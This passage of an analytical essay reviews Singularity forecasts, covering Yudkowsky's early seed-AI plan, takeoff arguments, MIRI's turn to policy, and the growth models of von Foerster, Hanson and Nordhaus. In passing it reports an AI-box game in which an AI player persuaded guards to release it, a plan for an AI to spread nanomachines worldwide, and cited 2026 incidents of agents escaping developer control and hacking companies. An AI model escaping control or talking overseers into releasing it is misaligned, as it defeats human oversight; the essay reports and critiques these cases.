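| Flare | A programming language that makes it easy to attach notes to programs, so that an AI can understand them | First open release within a year |
| Aicore One | A general reasoning system that programmers adapt to their own subjects | Ready for business in about four years |
| Self-optimising compiler | AI that can read and rewrite any program, including its own | No separate date |
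| Aicore Three | AI that learns to connect its own parts | No separate date |
| Elisson | An AI that can redesign itself creatively | No separate date |
| Transcendence | Elisson passes the human level | 2010 |

He estimated that $100,000 would be enough to start, and that an institute with $100 million to $1 billion should definitely reach the Singularity. AI companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars without producing a machine that surpasses people at everything.

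In the last stage, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer to run Elisson. Within days, the AI would develop nanotechnology in a small basement laboratory, and tiny machines would then spread around the world until they could disable nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky wanted the engineers to decide what goals the AI should have. He feared that a board of directors would lose its nerve at the last minute, and he also rejected a public vote. If American law got in the way, the project could move to Australia or China, or go underground.

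Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. By 1 September, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he had declared large parts of the plan obsolete. He now thought a private team might build the AI directly in three stages, without an AI industry or open-source development. The institute began work on Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

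The plan was right that programming would be an early and profitable use of AI. Yudkowsky also wrote that building a mind was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". But the way the leading AI systems of 2026 were built is much closer to that description, with a lot of data added, than to his carefully designed architecture.

### Seed AI and the sudden takeoff

Elisson was to be a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its greater intelligence to redesign itself again. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with this definition of recursive self-improvement, in which the system has to get better at improving itself, not only at its tasks.

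A compiler is a program that turns source code into machine code. If it makes programs run twice as fast, it can process its own code and then run twice as fast itself. But it still uses the same techniques, so processing itself again gains nothing. Yudkowsky expected his self-optimising compiler to stop in roughly this way, with a highly tuned version of its original design. A seed AI would have to discover new techniques, some of which would help it discover more. In ordinary progress, people improve their tools but not the brains that design them, whereas a seed AI would also improve its own ability to design.

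Yudkowsky concluded that an AI would pass quickly from well below the human level to well above it. Human intelligence evolved without redesigning itself, so he saw no reason for a self-improving AI to level off at the same point. He also argued that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, so programming ability should jump sharply near the human level.

The argument about evolution is sound, but an AI could still stop improving below the human level or slightly above it. The Neanderthal comparison provides little evidence, since Neanderthals had no computers. Yudkowsky himself had doubts about an earlier part of the plan, a worldwide pool in which AIs would share what they had learned. He wondered whether all the interesting results would come in the first two days. He thought a seed AI would do better because it would have a "spark of creativity", but he gave no way to predict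 whether that spark would keep producing improvements.

### One AI against a whole economy

The main objection is that no inventor works alone. Billions of people make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and together they have produced roughly exponential growth for many decades. An AI as capable as one person would add one worker to those billions. Most improvements to AI would still come from the tools, chips and knowledge that everyone else produces, so growth would speed up gradually as machines took over more of the work. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, attributes roughly this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary.

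To compare the possibilities, Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially. He asked what the equivalent number would be for an AI that spends its intelligence on becoming more intelligent, and described three cases:

- **k below 1.** Returns shrink too fast for growth to continue. Suppose the gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work put in. An AI that does 1,000 units of work gains 3 units, and if it adds those to its next attempt, it gains 3.0013.
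- **k slightly above 1.** Growth speeds up gradually, as the objection predicts.
- **k well above 1, with quick returns.** A single AI can improve itself enormously before the rest of the world has time to react.

Yudkowsky replied to this objection by arguing that farming, science and computers made people richer, but people could not use that wealth to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, he argued, so past economic growth is a poor guide to how fast it would improve. He also pointed out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified".

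The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. In the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late and the reaction needed them to keep going. Without the late neutrons, the same k would have given a doubling time of a tenth of a second. This is the same effect as Ord's generation time. Yudkowsky expected an AI to begin with improvements that need no new factories, such as rewriting its software and buying or stealing computer time. He expected that once these ran out, it would be intelligent enough to predict the structure of proteins, order custom ones by email and use them to build molecular factories.

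His reply shows that AI need not keep to the economy's past growth rate. It doesn't show that k is well above 1, and he presented the size of the returns as an open problem. The reply also only partly answers the objection, because an AI needs more chips to have a bigger brain, and the economy has to make them. The remaining dispute is over how far an AI could get with the chips that already exist.

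Part of Yudkowsky's scenario has since happened differently. Google DeepMind trained a neural network, AlphaFold, solely to predict protein structures, and in 2020 it did so accurately for most test proteins. It could not redesign itself, and no molecular factories followed. Abilities that Yudkowsky expected to arrive together in one mind can arrive separately, years apart, which gives people more time to react.

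### From hastening the event to preventing it

In 2000, Yudkowsky doubted that it mattered whether a mature mind had started out as "a baby human or a baby AI". He worried more that nervous directors would interfere with the AI's design by demanding rules like Asimov's. Over the next three years, he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. His belief in a sudden takeoff then became a reason for caution, because if a machine can go from below the human level to far above it within days, its makers may have only one chance to get its goals right.

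The institute's stated purpose had included safety from the start. Its tax filings described the goal as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, where "Friendly" meant benevolent by design. In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* still described the institute's long-term purpose as directly bringing about the Singularity, but the institute had also begun to promote Friendly AI to other projects. In 2002 he tested an argument much like Vinge's about confinement. He played an AI locked in a computer, and two volunteers took turns as the guard who could release it. Both let him out. Two games are a very small test, and he kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge how he did it.

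The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013. The immediate reason was that Singularity University, a separate organisation, had bought its annual conference, and the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. MIRI (2013) said its mission was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", although the institute's original purpose had been to create such an intelligence. Yudkowsky later advised readers of his website to forget the word "Singularity", because it had picked up "unsavory connotations" and his version of the idea had little to do with Moore's law.

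In 2023 MIRI turned to policy, aiming to get governments to stop progress towards superhuman AI. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) explain that MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They still believe that AI will pass quickly through the human level, and now cite Go as evidence. Within a year, Go programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one against the best. But Go has fixed rules and lets a program practise against itself millions of times in a few days, which little scientific or engineering work allows.

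In November 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some AI research. MIRI (2026) repeated in May that if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. In 2000, Yudkowsky had considered China as a refuge from American regulators, but by October 2026 MIRI was collecting official Chinese statements to show that China was willing to cooperate on regulation.

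Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, also published a book in September 2025 arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) cited AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's control in the summer of 2026 and hacked other companies. These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably control AI agents, but they are weak evidence about whether a takeoff would be sudden.

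### Two critics of inevitability

In 2004, two writers objected to the idea that people could do nothing about the Singularity. One was the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who spoke in San Francisco that June for the Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking. According to the foundation's summary, he treated the Singularity both as a real threat and as "a fond fantasy worth cruel dismemberment".

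Sterling thought the fantasy came from never defining "intelligence", which made it easy to "divide by zero" and reach infinite speed. He mocked believers who saw no need to raise money or persuade voters because they took a smooth curve on a graph as proof that they would soon be superhuman. This is a fair criticism of some of Kurzweil's followers, but not of Yudkowsky, who had planned both fundraising and publicity in detail. Sterling also said that the Singularity had "no business model", a claim that looks less convincing in hindsight.

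He was more perceptive about what a Singularity might be like. He compared it with the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses, and observed that the bomb had once seemed to open a new era but had become one problem among many. If a Singularity came, he expected several, on different schedules, and thought the people living through them would find most things banal. AI's uneven progress has been rather like this so far.

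Sterling saw the industrialisation of human thought as the threat, and he suggested ways to slow it down. Scientists could give their highest honours for restraint rather than for dangerous discoveries, or commercial work could destroy the prestige of science. After a disaster that levelled cities, a world government might suppress the technology by force. AI research has since become highly commercial and has sped up.

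In *Open the Future* (2004), the futurist Jamais Cascio argued that enthusiasts and opponents both make the mistake of treating people as powerless. He rejected bans because he thought they would drive research into secret laboratories run by governments and corporations. He wanted researchers to publish how the new technologies work, so that millions of people could look for dangers and develop defences, much as users of open-source software find and repair its flaws. He proposed starting by putting publicly funded research in the public domain and easing the restrictions on academic publishing that followed the attacks of September 2001. Yudkowsky's revised plan, in which a private team would quietly build a mind that changed everyone's life, was the kind of project Cascio opposed.

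Openness works best when defenders can act as fast as attackers. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within days, but a vaccine usually takes much longer, and a sudden takeoff might leave no time for any defence. Cascio also weakened his own case for choice by arguing that competition between countries drove the technology and that none would risk falling behind, whatever treaties it had signed. Vinge argued something similar. On this view, people can choose who controls the technology but not whether anyone builds it.

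If Cascio is right about treaties, MIRI's proposed agreement would fail too. His example was secret biological weapons laboratories, which are small and easy to hide. But training the largest AI models takes huge data centres, so inspectors would have a better chance of catching violations, at least until new methods let people build equally capable models with far fewer chips.

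## Growth-data forecasts by von Foerster and Hanson

Moravec, Kurzweil and Solomonoff wrote equations for machines that did not exist yet, so they had no record to check the equations against. Other researchers searched estimates of world population and economic output, which go back thousands of years, for signs of a coming break. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted population to a curve that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Robin Hanson later described economic history as a few long eras of steady growth, each far faster than the one before, and asked when the next might begin.

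### The 1960 forecast

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois and published their forecast in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it gets denser, because its members compete for food and predators find them more easily. The resulting S-curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. The three researchers suspected that people were different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean better technology and living conditions, and therefore faster growth.

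They let the growth rate per person rise with the population N:

(1/N) dN/dt = aN^(1/k)

Here, a and k are constants that have to come from data. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

which is infinite at the date t₀. The authors called this date "doomsday". They collected 24 estimates of world population, covering the years from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed merely to repeat another. The best fit was

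N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7 percent. Because k is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time that remains. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The fraction 0.87 falls in mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday, and the fit had a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years.

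Von Foerster and his colleagues also estimated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same formula and the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula gives absurd results when extended far enough into the past, although this shrinking error makes it look trustworthy. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

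### When the curve failed

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, both for the middle of the year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

Demographers disliked the paper from the start. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn expected the forecast to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", a remark from *Science* that Slashdot reprints in *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). But the formula stayed fairly close to the actual population for three decades, and its figures were too low until the early 1990s.

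Writers still disagree about when the formula failed. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, dates the failure to 1961. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern puts it around 1993, and the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the curve in 1994. The date depends on whether one looks at the growth rate or the total population. The formula needs a growth rate that keeps rising, from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3 percent in 1993. The real rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and was below the formula's by the late 1970s. By then the population was ahead of the curve, and it stayed ahead until about 1993, some thirty years after growth began to slow.

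### Why it failed

Demographers pointed out that the doubling time of a human population cannot fall below the nine months of a pregnancy. This is an early version of Ord's argument about generation time, and it rules out an infinite population. But it doesn't explain why growth slowed, because the slowdown began when the doubling time was still more than thirty years.

The formula assumes that better technology always leads to more people. For most of history it did, because a better harvest meant more children survived. In the 20th century, parents in one country after another began to have fewer children than they could feed, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Technology kept improving, but the gains led to higher incomes instead of larger families.

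Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the criticism is a little unfair to the paper, which ends by urging people to make that choice. It calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady the way a thermostat holds a temperature. This would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not believe the literal forecast and was using it to argue for population control, for example through heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

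According to Mapping Ignorance, the birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level. This is almost exactly what the paper recommended. Some governments, above all China's, pushed hard for smaller families, but birth rates also fell steeply in countries that never penalised large ones. Humanity is probably now below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run, according to an analysis in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). The population is still growing because so many people are of childbearing age.

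The arrival of 13 November 2026 settled very little, because the forecast had already failed by the end of the 1990s and its margin of error runs until 2032. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Slashdot also quotes, calls the failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that this misses the joke. Rocha discussed the doomsday paper with von Foerster and believes its larger point was that complex systems adapt, so nobody can predict them from past data alone.

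Whatever von Foerster intended, his curve had most of what people look for in a forecast: a long record, a small error, a plausible cause and a date that barely moved as new data came in. It still failed within a generation because parents had fewer children, and nothing in the previous two thousand years of population totals indicated that they would.

### Yakovenko's refit

The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits them all. Until about 3000 BCE, the population grew roughly exponentially, taking 2,800 years to increase by a factor of 2.7. Growth then slowly accelerated. Around 1700, the population began to grow much faster, close to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial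 Revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. The steep hyperbola held for only three centuries, which gives some support to Birchenall's word "exceptional".

After 2000 the population fell behind the hyperbola, so Yakovenko replaced the infinity with a peak:

N = 263 billion/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

The 32 has little effect far from 2030, where the curve is almost the old hyperbola, but near 2030 it keeps the denominator from reaching zero. The projected population therefore peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion and, because the formula is symmetrical around that year, falls to 5.82 billion by 2062.

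The fit up to 2023 is good, but the forecast is hard to believe. Yakovenko's data give a population of 8.06 billion in 2023, and births exceed deaths by about 70 million a year, so the population would have passed his peak around the end of 2025. To reach 5.82 billion by 2062, deaths would have to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year from 2030. Low birth rates alone cannot cause that so quickly. The United Nations, which counts people by age, expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko chose a curve that avoids infinity, but nothing about births or deaths requires the decline to mirror the rise.

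### Alexander's cancelled singularity

In 2019 Alexander applied the same history to the economy by plotting how long the world economy took to double at different times. The doubling times shrank for thousands of years, on a trend that would have reached zero sometime in the early 21st century, but they stopped shrinking around 1960. Alexander concluded that the world had been heading for an economic singularity, and that falling population growth had cancelled it. He called the argument very speculative and credited the researcher Paul Christiano with most of its good ideas.

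His explanation starts from a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The loop broke when parents stopped using extra wealth to have more children. Machines such as tractors made up for some of the missing workers, but they could not invent better machines. A rich society can send more of its people to university, but it cannot quickly produce more people.

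AI could restore this feedback loop. If companies can buy computers that do research, more money again leads to more research, the discoveries produce more money, and growth can accelerate as it did before 1960. The machines only have to do research and become more numerous as the economy grows, even if they are no smarter than people. Alexander expected something else to stop the process eventually, though perhaps not before things had become very strange.

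Unlike Kurzweil's charts, the argument explains both the long acceleration and its end. But slower population growth cannot have stopped the acceleration in the 1960s by reducing the number of researchers, because it began only in 1965, and a child born that year could hardly have worked as a researcher before the late 1980s. The number of researchers also kept growing after 1960, much faster than the population, yet economic growth did not speed up. Ideas were probably getting harder to find. If so, turning money into researchers restores the old acceleration only if the extra researchers outweigh that difficulty, as in the models based on Jones's equation.

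The early data are also less reliable than the smooth line makes them look. Nobody measured world output in 1000 BCE. Economists estimate it by multiplying a rough guess at the population by an income per person close to subsistence, so for most of history the economic curve largely repeats the population curve.

### What fast growth would require

Hanson began with a question that Alexander's loop leaves open, namely what a technology has to do to speed up the whole economy. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, treated growth as a market for investment. Technology determines how many worthwhile projects there are, and human patience determines how much people save to pay for them. In his model, the total return on the worst project that still finds an investor is

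A = (p − an)/(i − as)

- p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3 percent a year.
- n is population growth, 1.4 percent a year in the mid-1990s.
- a measures aversion to risk, and Hanson set it to 1.
- i is the fraction of a project's return that the investor keeps, which he guessed at 50 percent. The rest benefits other people, for example those who copy an invention.
- s is the fraction of all capital that people use to make more capital.

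The economy grows at the rate s × A. With Hanson's figures, it responds to saving like this:

| Saving (s) | Return on the worst project (A) | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (1995) | 10% | 3.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 49% | 160% | 78% |
| 50% | infinite | infinite |

Growth is slow at most saving rates and rises sharply as the rate approaches 50 percent. Hanson estimated that saving in this broad sense, which includes education, had risen from 7 percent in 1750 to 25 percent in 1905 and 34 percent in 1995. At the 20th-century pace of a tenth of a percentage point a year, the remaining 16 points would take 160 years, so he expected fast growth in about a century and a half.

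The falling birth rate, which made von Foerster's forecast wrong, has since set back Hanson's too. Population growth has dropped from 1.4 percent to about 0.9 percent a year, while income per person still grows by roughly 2 percent. With these numbers, Hanson's equations give a saving rate of 29 percent instead of 34.

In 1998 Hanson doubted that any single technology could bring the date forward. To do so, a technology would have to raise the return on even the world's worst investment, which would mean improving nearly every kind of capital. Most inventions run into bottlenecks first. Even if power stations produced electricity for free, households would still pay for delivery, which makes up most of the price. Computers had become vastly cheaper, but companies could not train people to use them well at a similar pace.

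### Hunting, farming and industry

Two years later, Hanson fitted growth curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Three exponential eras described the estimates well, with the economy doubling at a steady pace within each era.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

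The last doubling time, 6.3 years, would mean growth of nearly 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never come close to. In Hanson's model, today's economy is still a mixture of farming and industry, and it would reach this pace if industry took over completely. In a 2008 article, he used a more realistic fifteen years for industry, which lowers the second speed-up to a factor of about 60.

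If a new era sped up growth by as much as the earlier ones did, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days based on Hanson's figures from 2000, or every three weeks to three months based on his figures from 2008. He thought such an era might begin within the next century, but he described the evidence as weak.

By 2008 Hanson thought that machines able to do the work of human minds could be the technology he had been unable to name in 1998. He thought detailed copies of human brains running on computers might come first. Almost everything people make takes labour, so machines that made labour cheap would raise the return on almost every investment, as his earlier argument required.

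A rough calculation shows why the effect could be so large. Workers receive about two thirds of income, and the owners of machines, buildings and land receive most of the rest. If a country doubles its capital but not its workers, output rises by only about a quarter (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), so each further round of investment adds less output. If factories can also make the workers, the country can double both, and output doubles. Growth then depends on how fast factories can reproduce themselves and their workforce. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, while copying a trained program takes minutes once the computers exist.

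The bottlenecks Hanson described in 1998 still apply to the computers and everything else the machine workers would need. An economy that doubles every month would have to double its mines, power stations and ports just as often, unless it could grow without them. During its fastest expansion, from 2000 to 2006, China took about six years to double its electricity supply. Machine labour is a good reason to expect growth well above today's 3 percent, but it does not by itself explain why the economy should double in a month rather than, say, two years. Hanson based the shorter doubling time on the pattern of past eras.

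### How much two transitions can show

Three eras contain only two transitions, which is very little data for predicting a third. Suppose that every transition multiplies the growth rate by a random factor, that the logarithms of these factors follow a bell curve, and that the two known factors are 250 and 60. The standard formula for predicting the next value then gives a 50% chance that it lies between 36 and 420, which means a doubling time between two weeks and five months. The 90% prediction range is far wider. It runs from a twentyfold slowdown, with the economy doubling in 300 years, to a 300,000-fold speed-up, with the economy doubling in less than half an hour. The calculation also assumes that there will be another transition.

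The date is just as uncertain. Hanson found that each era enlarged the economy by a factor of a few hundred before the next took over. World output has grown roughly fortyfold since 1900. If the next era begins once output has grown 300-fold from that year, output has to double nearly three more times. At the recent pace of one doubling every 23 years, that would happen around 2090. Counting from 1800 or 1950 instead would shift the date by decades, and the data don't determine which starting year is right.

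It isn't clear that the eras are real. Alexander and Christiano saw one continuous acceleration up to 1960, in which the Industrial Revolution was not a break. Hanson saw separate steps, and Yakovenko found a change in the trend around 1700 in population data alone. The early figures are too rough to settle the matter, but the answer affects how to interpret the steady growth since the 1960s. If history was a single hyperbola, that growth means the trend has ended. If it was a series of steps, steady growth is expected in the middle of an era and doesn't indicate whether another step is coming.

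Hanson's forecast is more robust than von Foerster's but harder to test, because nothing that happens before the next transition can count strongly against it. The transition might come with little warning, since the changes to farming and industry each took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. By that standard, the next would take less than about twenty years.

### Nordhaus's tests

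The economist William Nordhaus looked for warning signs of a singularity in recent economic statistics. In a paper circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, he defined an economic singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year and asked what the statistics should look like beforehand.

Whether steadily cheaper computing speeds up economic growth depends on how easily information technology can replace labour and ordinary goods. If it is a good substitute, people switch to it, the fast-improving part of the economy grows in importance, and total growth accelerates. If it is a poor substitute, people spend a shrinking share of their money on computing as its price falls, and slow-improving sectors such as nursing and construction come to dominate the economy. In that case, even infinitely cheap computing would not make the whole economy grow fast.

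Nordhaus derived seven tests from this and applied them mostly to American data.

| What he measured | What a coming singularity implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | It shifts towards the goods whose prices fall fastest | Failed |
| Productivity | Its growth accelerates | Failed |
| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100 percent | Passed |
| Capital per unit of output | It rises | Failed |
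| Prices of capital goods | They fall faster and faster | Failed |
| Computers and software as a share of capital | It rises | Passed |
| Wages | Their growth accelerates | Failed |

The economy passed two tests out of seven, and both trends were slow. Extending them, Nordhaus put the singularity a century or more away.

Nordhaus's data end before the current wave of AI, and at least one of the two trends has continued. In 2025 workers' share of income in American business fell below 54 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, from about 63 percent in 2000. If capital keeps gaining at that rate, it will receive 80 percent of income early in the 22nd century, so the update hardly changes his estimate. AI may not be the main cause of the fall, because most of it came before companies used AI widely. Productivity growth has picked up since 2023 but is still no faster than it was around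 2000.

Nordhaus's tests can detect a singularity that builds up over decades, but they are less suited to one that starts when machines take over the last tasks that only people can do. Until then, the remaining human work limits everything that depends on it, and computing looks like a poor substitute for labour. After that, the ease of substitution could change within a few years, and Nordhaus's figures would show it only afterwards. His results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in the 2010s. As a forecast for a century, they have the same weakness as von Foerster's curve, because both depend on the relationships in the data staying as they are.

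## Reynolds and Vinge on AI, assemblers and space, 2006 and 2007

Growth data cannot show which technology would cause a break, and futurists in the early 2000s usually expected several such technologies. Besides strong AI, they wrote about molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build objects by positioning reactive molecules under computer control. They also expected companies to take over spaceflight from state agencies. The law professor Glenn Reynolds covered all three subjects in a popular book in 2006. A year later, Vinge asked what people should plan for if strong AI never arrived.

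### From space colonies to nanotechnology

The three ideas have little in common technically, but many of the same people promoted them. In *California Dreamin'*, the historian W. Patrick McCray traces this history to the 1970s. In March 1972 the Club of Rome published *The Limits to Growth*, which started a fierce debate about whether the world had to stop economic growth and control its population. Some scientists and engineers refused to accept such limits and looked for technologies that would remove them. McCray calls these people "visioneers" because they combined a vision of a changed society with detailed engineering studies.

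In the autumn of 1969 Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, asked his best students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for a growing technological civilisation. Lifting people and materials off even a small planet like Mars takes a lot of energy, so he proposed closed, self-regulating settlements in open space. He estimated that the first would cost about $30 billion, not much more than the $25 billion spent on the Apollo programme, but his estimate relied on several optimistic assumptions. By 1980 the United States had dozens of pro-space groups with some 40,000 members. One of them, the L5 Society, took its name from a point on the Moon's orbit where a colony could hold its position.

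Eric Drexler started out in this movement. As an undergraduate he worked as O'Neill's research assistant, helped organise the L5 Society and wrote about asteroid mining. In 1977 he predicted, "I probably won't die on this planet". He then turned to molecules, arguing in a 1981 paper that engineers who could design proteins could make molecular devices, use those to build better devices, and eventually make objects to exact atomic specifications. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) explained the idea to general readers and discussed AI, life extension and space.

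That year Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute to promote nanotechnology, and they recruited its first members from the pro-space movement. James Bennett, who helped them, also started rocket companies. One company's motor technology was later used in SpaceShipOne, the first privately funded craft to carry a person into space. Much of the institute's money came from Silicon Valley programmers, who Peterson said loved the idea of doing with atoms what they already did with bits. Mitchell Kapor, who later bet against Kurzweil on the Turing test, was an early donor. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky served on the institute's board, supervised Drexler's doctorate and had been Kurzweil's mentor.

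This shared history explains why the three forecasts so often appeared together. Their supporters had read the same books and gone to the same conferences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Critics still group the forecasts too. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, which Farrell (2026) reviews in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, has both "AI Overlords" and "Space Empires" in its subtitle. But the forecasts' common origin doesn't show that any of the technologies depends on the others.

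### Reynolds's thesis about individuals

Reynolds belonged to the same circle. He had been executive chairman of the National Space Society, into which the L5 Society had merged in 1987, and he was a director of the Foresight Institute. Foresight Institute's *Reynolds interviews Kurzweil* excerpts a conversation about *The Singularity Is Near* from Reynolds's widely read blog, Instapundit. In *An Army of Davids* (2006), he argues that technology is moving power from large organisations, the Goliaths, to individuals. Chapters 9 to 12 apply this to nanotechnology, long life, space and the Singularity.

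The mechanism is the falling cost of equipment and know-how. The Week's *An Army of Davids* gives three of Reynolds's examples, brewing beer, publishing and recording music, which once required capital and knowledge that few people had. He did all three himself. Economists would say the minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a producer can compete, had fallen. This explains blogs well, and it would also explain the effect of assemblers, if they worked, because a machine that could make almost anything would put a factory in every home. In passages that appear in Foresight Institute's *New Reynolds' book covers nanotech & power*, he suggests that nanotechnology may be "the ultimate empowerer of ordinary people".

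Reynolds knew that the same machines would give small groups powers that only states had held, and that some groups would use those powers to do harm. He thought nanotechnology would be less threatening if everyone had it than if a government had a monopoly on it, partly because a world where everyone had it would be rich. John Walker, a co-founder of the software company Autodesk and an early supporter of Drexler, agreed. In *Reading List*, Walker (2006) argued that good people far outnumber bad ones and would work like an immune system against them.

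That only follows if defending is about as easy as attacking. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, there would be about eight thousand such people in the world, and everyone else's good intentions would not help much if a single attacker's success were enough to cause it. The critic Andrew Keen complained, in the Washington Examiner's *Army of One*, that Reynolds admits his conclusions depend on one's view of human nature but never defends his own view. The balance between attack and defence seems the larger gap in the argument, because defending could still be much harder than attacking even if almost everyone meant well.

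The chapter on long life fits the thesis less well. Heleen (2006), in *Review of An Army of Davids by Glenn Reynolds*, objected that people do not gain power just by living longer. According to *Book review* (2006), Reynolds expected longer lives to make people more productive and creative. But the people who run large organisations would benefit in the same way, so the balance between Davids and Goliaths might not change.

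*An Army of…Venus explorers!* (2006) recounts that Reynolds's next chapter, "Space: It's Not Just for Governments Anymore", partly blames NASA's bureaucratic inertia and bookkeeping for the loss of the Apollo era's momentum. In an interview with HobbySpace, a website for space enthusiasts, Reynolds said that NASA was becoming steadily less relevant to human spaceflight, and he recommended prizes and space tourism. He conceded that space needs much more capital than computing, because a launch company has to be big enough to build and operate several rockets. He named Amazon's billionaire founder, Jeff Bezos, as one of the new investors. When a billionaire's company takes over from a state agency, one powerful organisation has replaced another. The book also discusses Project Orion, an old plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, and Walker joked that he would love to work on that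 "garage start-up".

The Singularity fits Reynolds's thesis worst of all. The Daily Omnivore's *An Army of Davids* (2012) reports that Reynolds expected people to gain abilities such as regrowing limbs and breathing underwater, which he compared with pacemakers and steroid treatments. This resembles Kurzweil's merger, but in Vinge's first route the machines have the new powers, so ordinary people lose along with large institutions. The leading AI systems of 2026 don't fit the thesis closely either. Ordinary people can use them cheaply, but building them costs so much that a few companies control them.

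Reynolds also expected business and social life in the 21st century to resemble the 18th, with many more people working for themselves. Comparing the future with a known century means assuming that old models will still work, whereas the Singularity is supposed to make them useless. Walker asked what would happen to people without the ability or drive to run a business, since machines had already taken much of the work they might have done in the 18th century. With strong AI, the same worry would apply to the entrepreneurs.

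Reynolds did not separate fast growth from a break. *A POINT OF SINGULARITY* quotes his review of Kurzweil's book, in which he described most technological progress as "exponential, happening by giant leaps", although exponential growth has no leaps.

Reynolds did not expect large organisations to disappear. In P2P Foundation's *Army of Davids*, he says that the internet doesn't make nation-states obsolete, because its users live in the real world, where governments can coerce them. By February 2026 he sounded more worried about individuals. In an essay that *Glenn Reynolds Jumps The Shark At Warp Speed* (2026) attacks, he wrote that AI had advanced further than anyone expected, "except possibly Kurzweil", but that there was no sign of longer lifespans. He added that his next book would warn that "bots don’t have to be brilliant to fool and manipulate humans".

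### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

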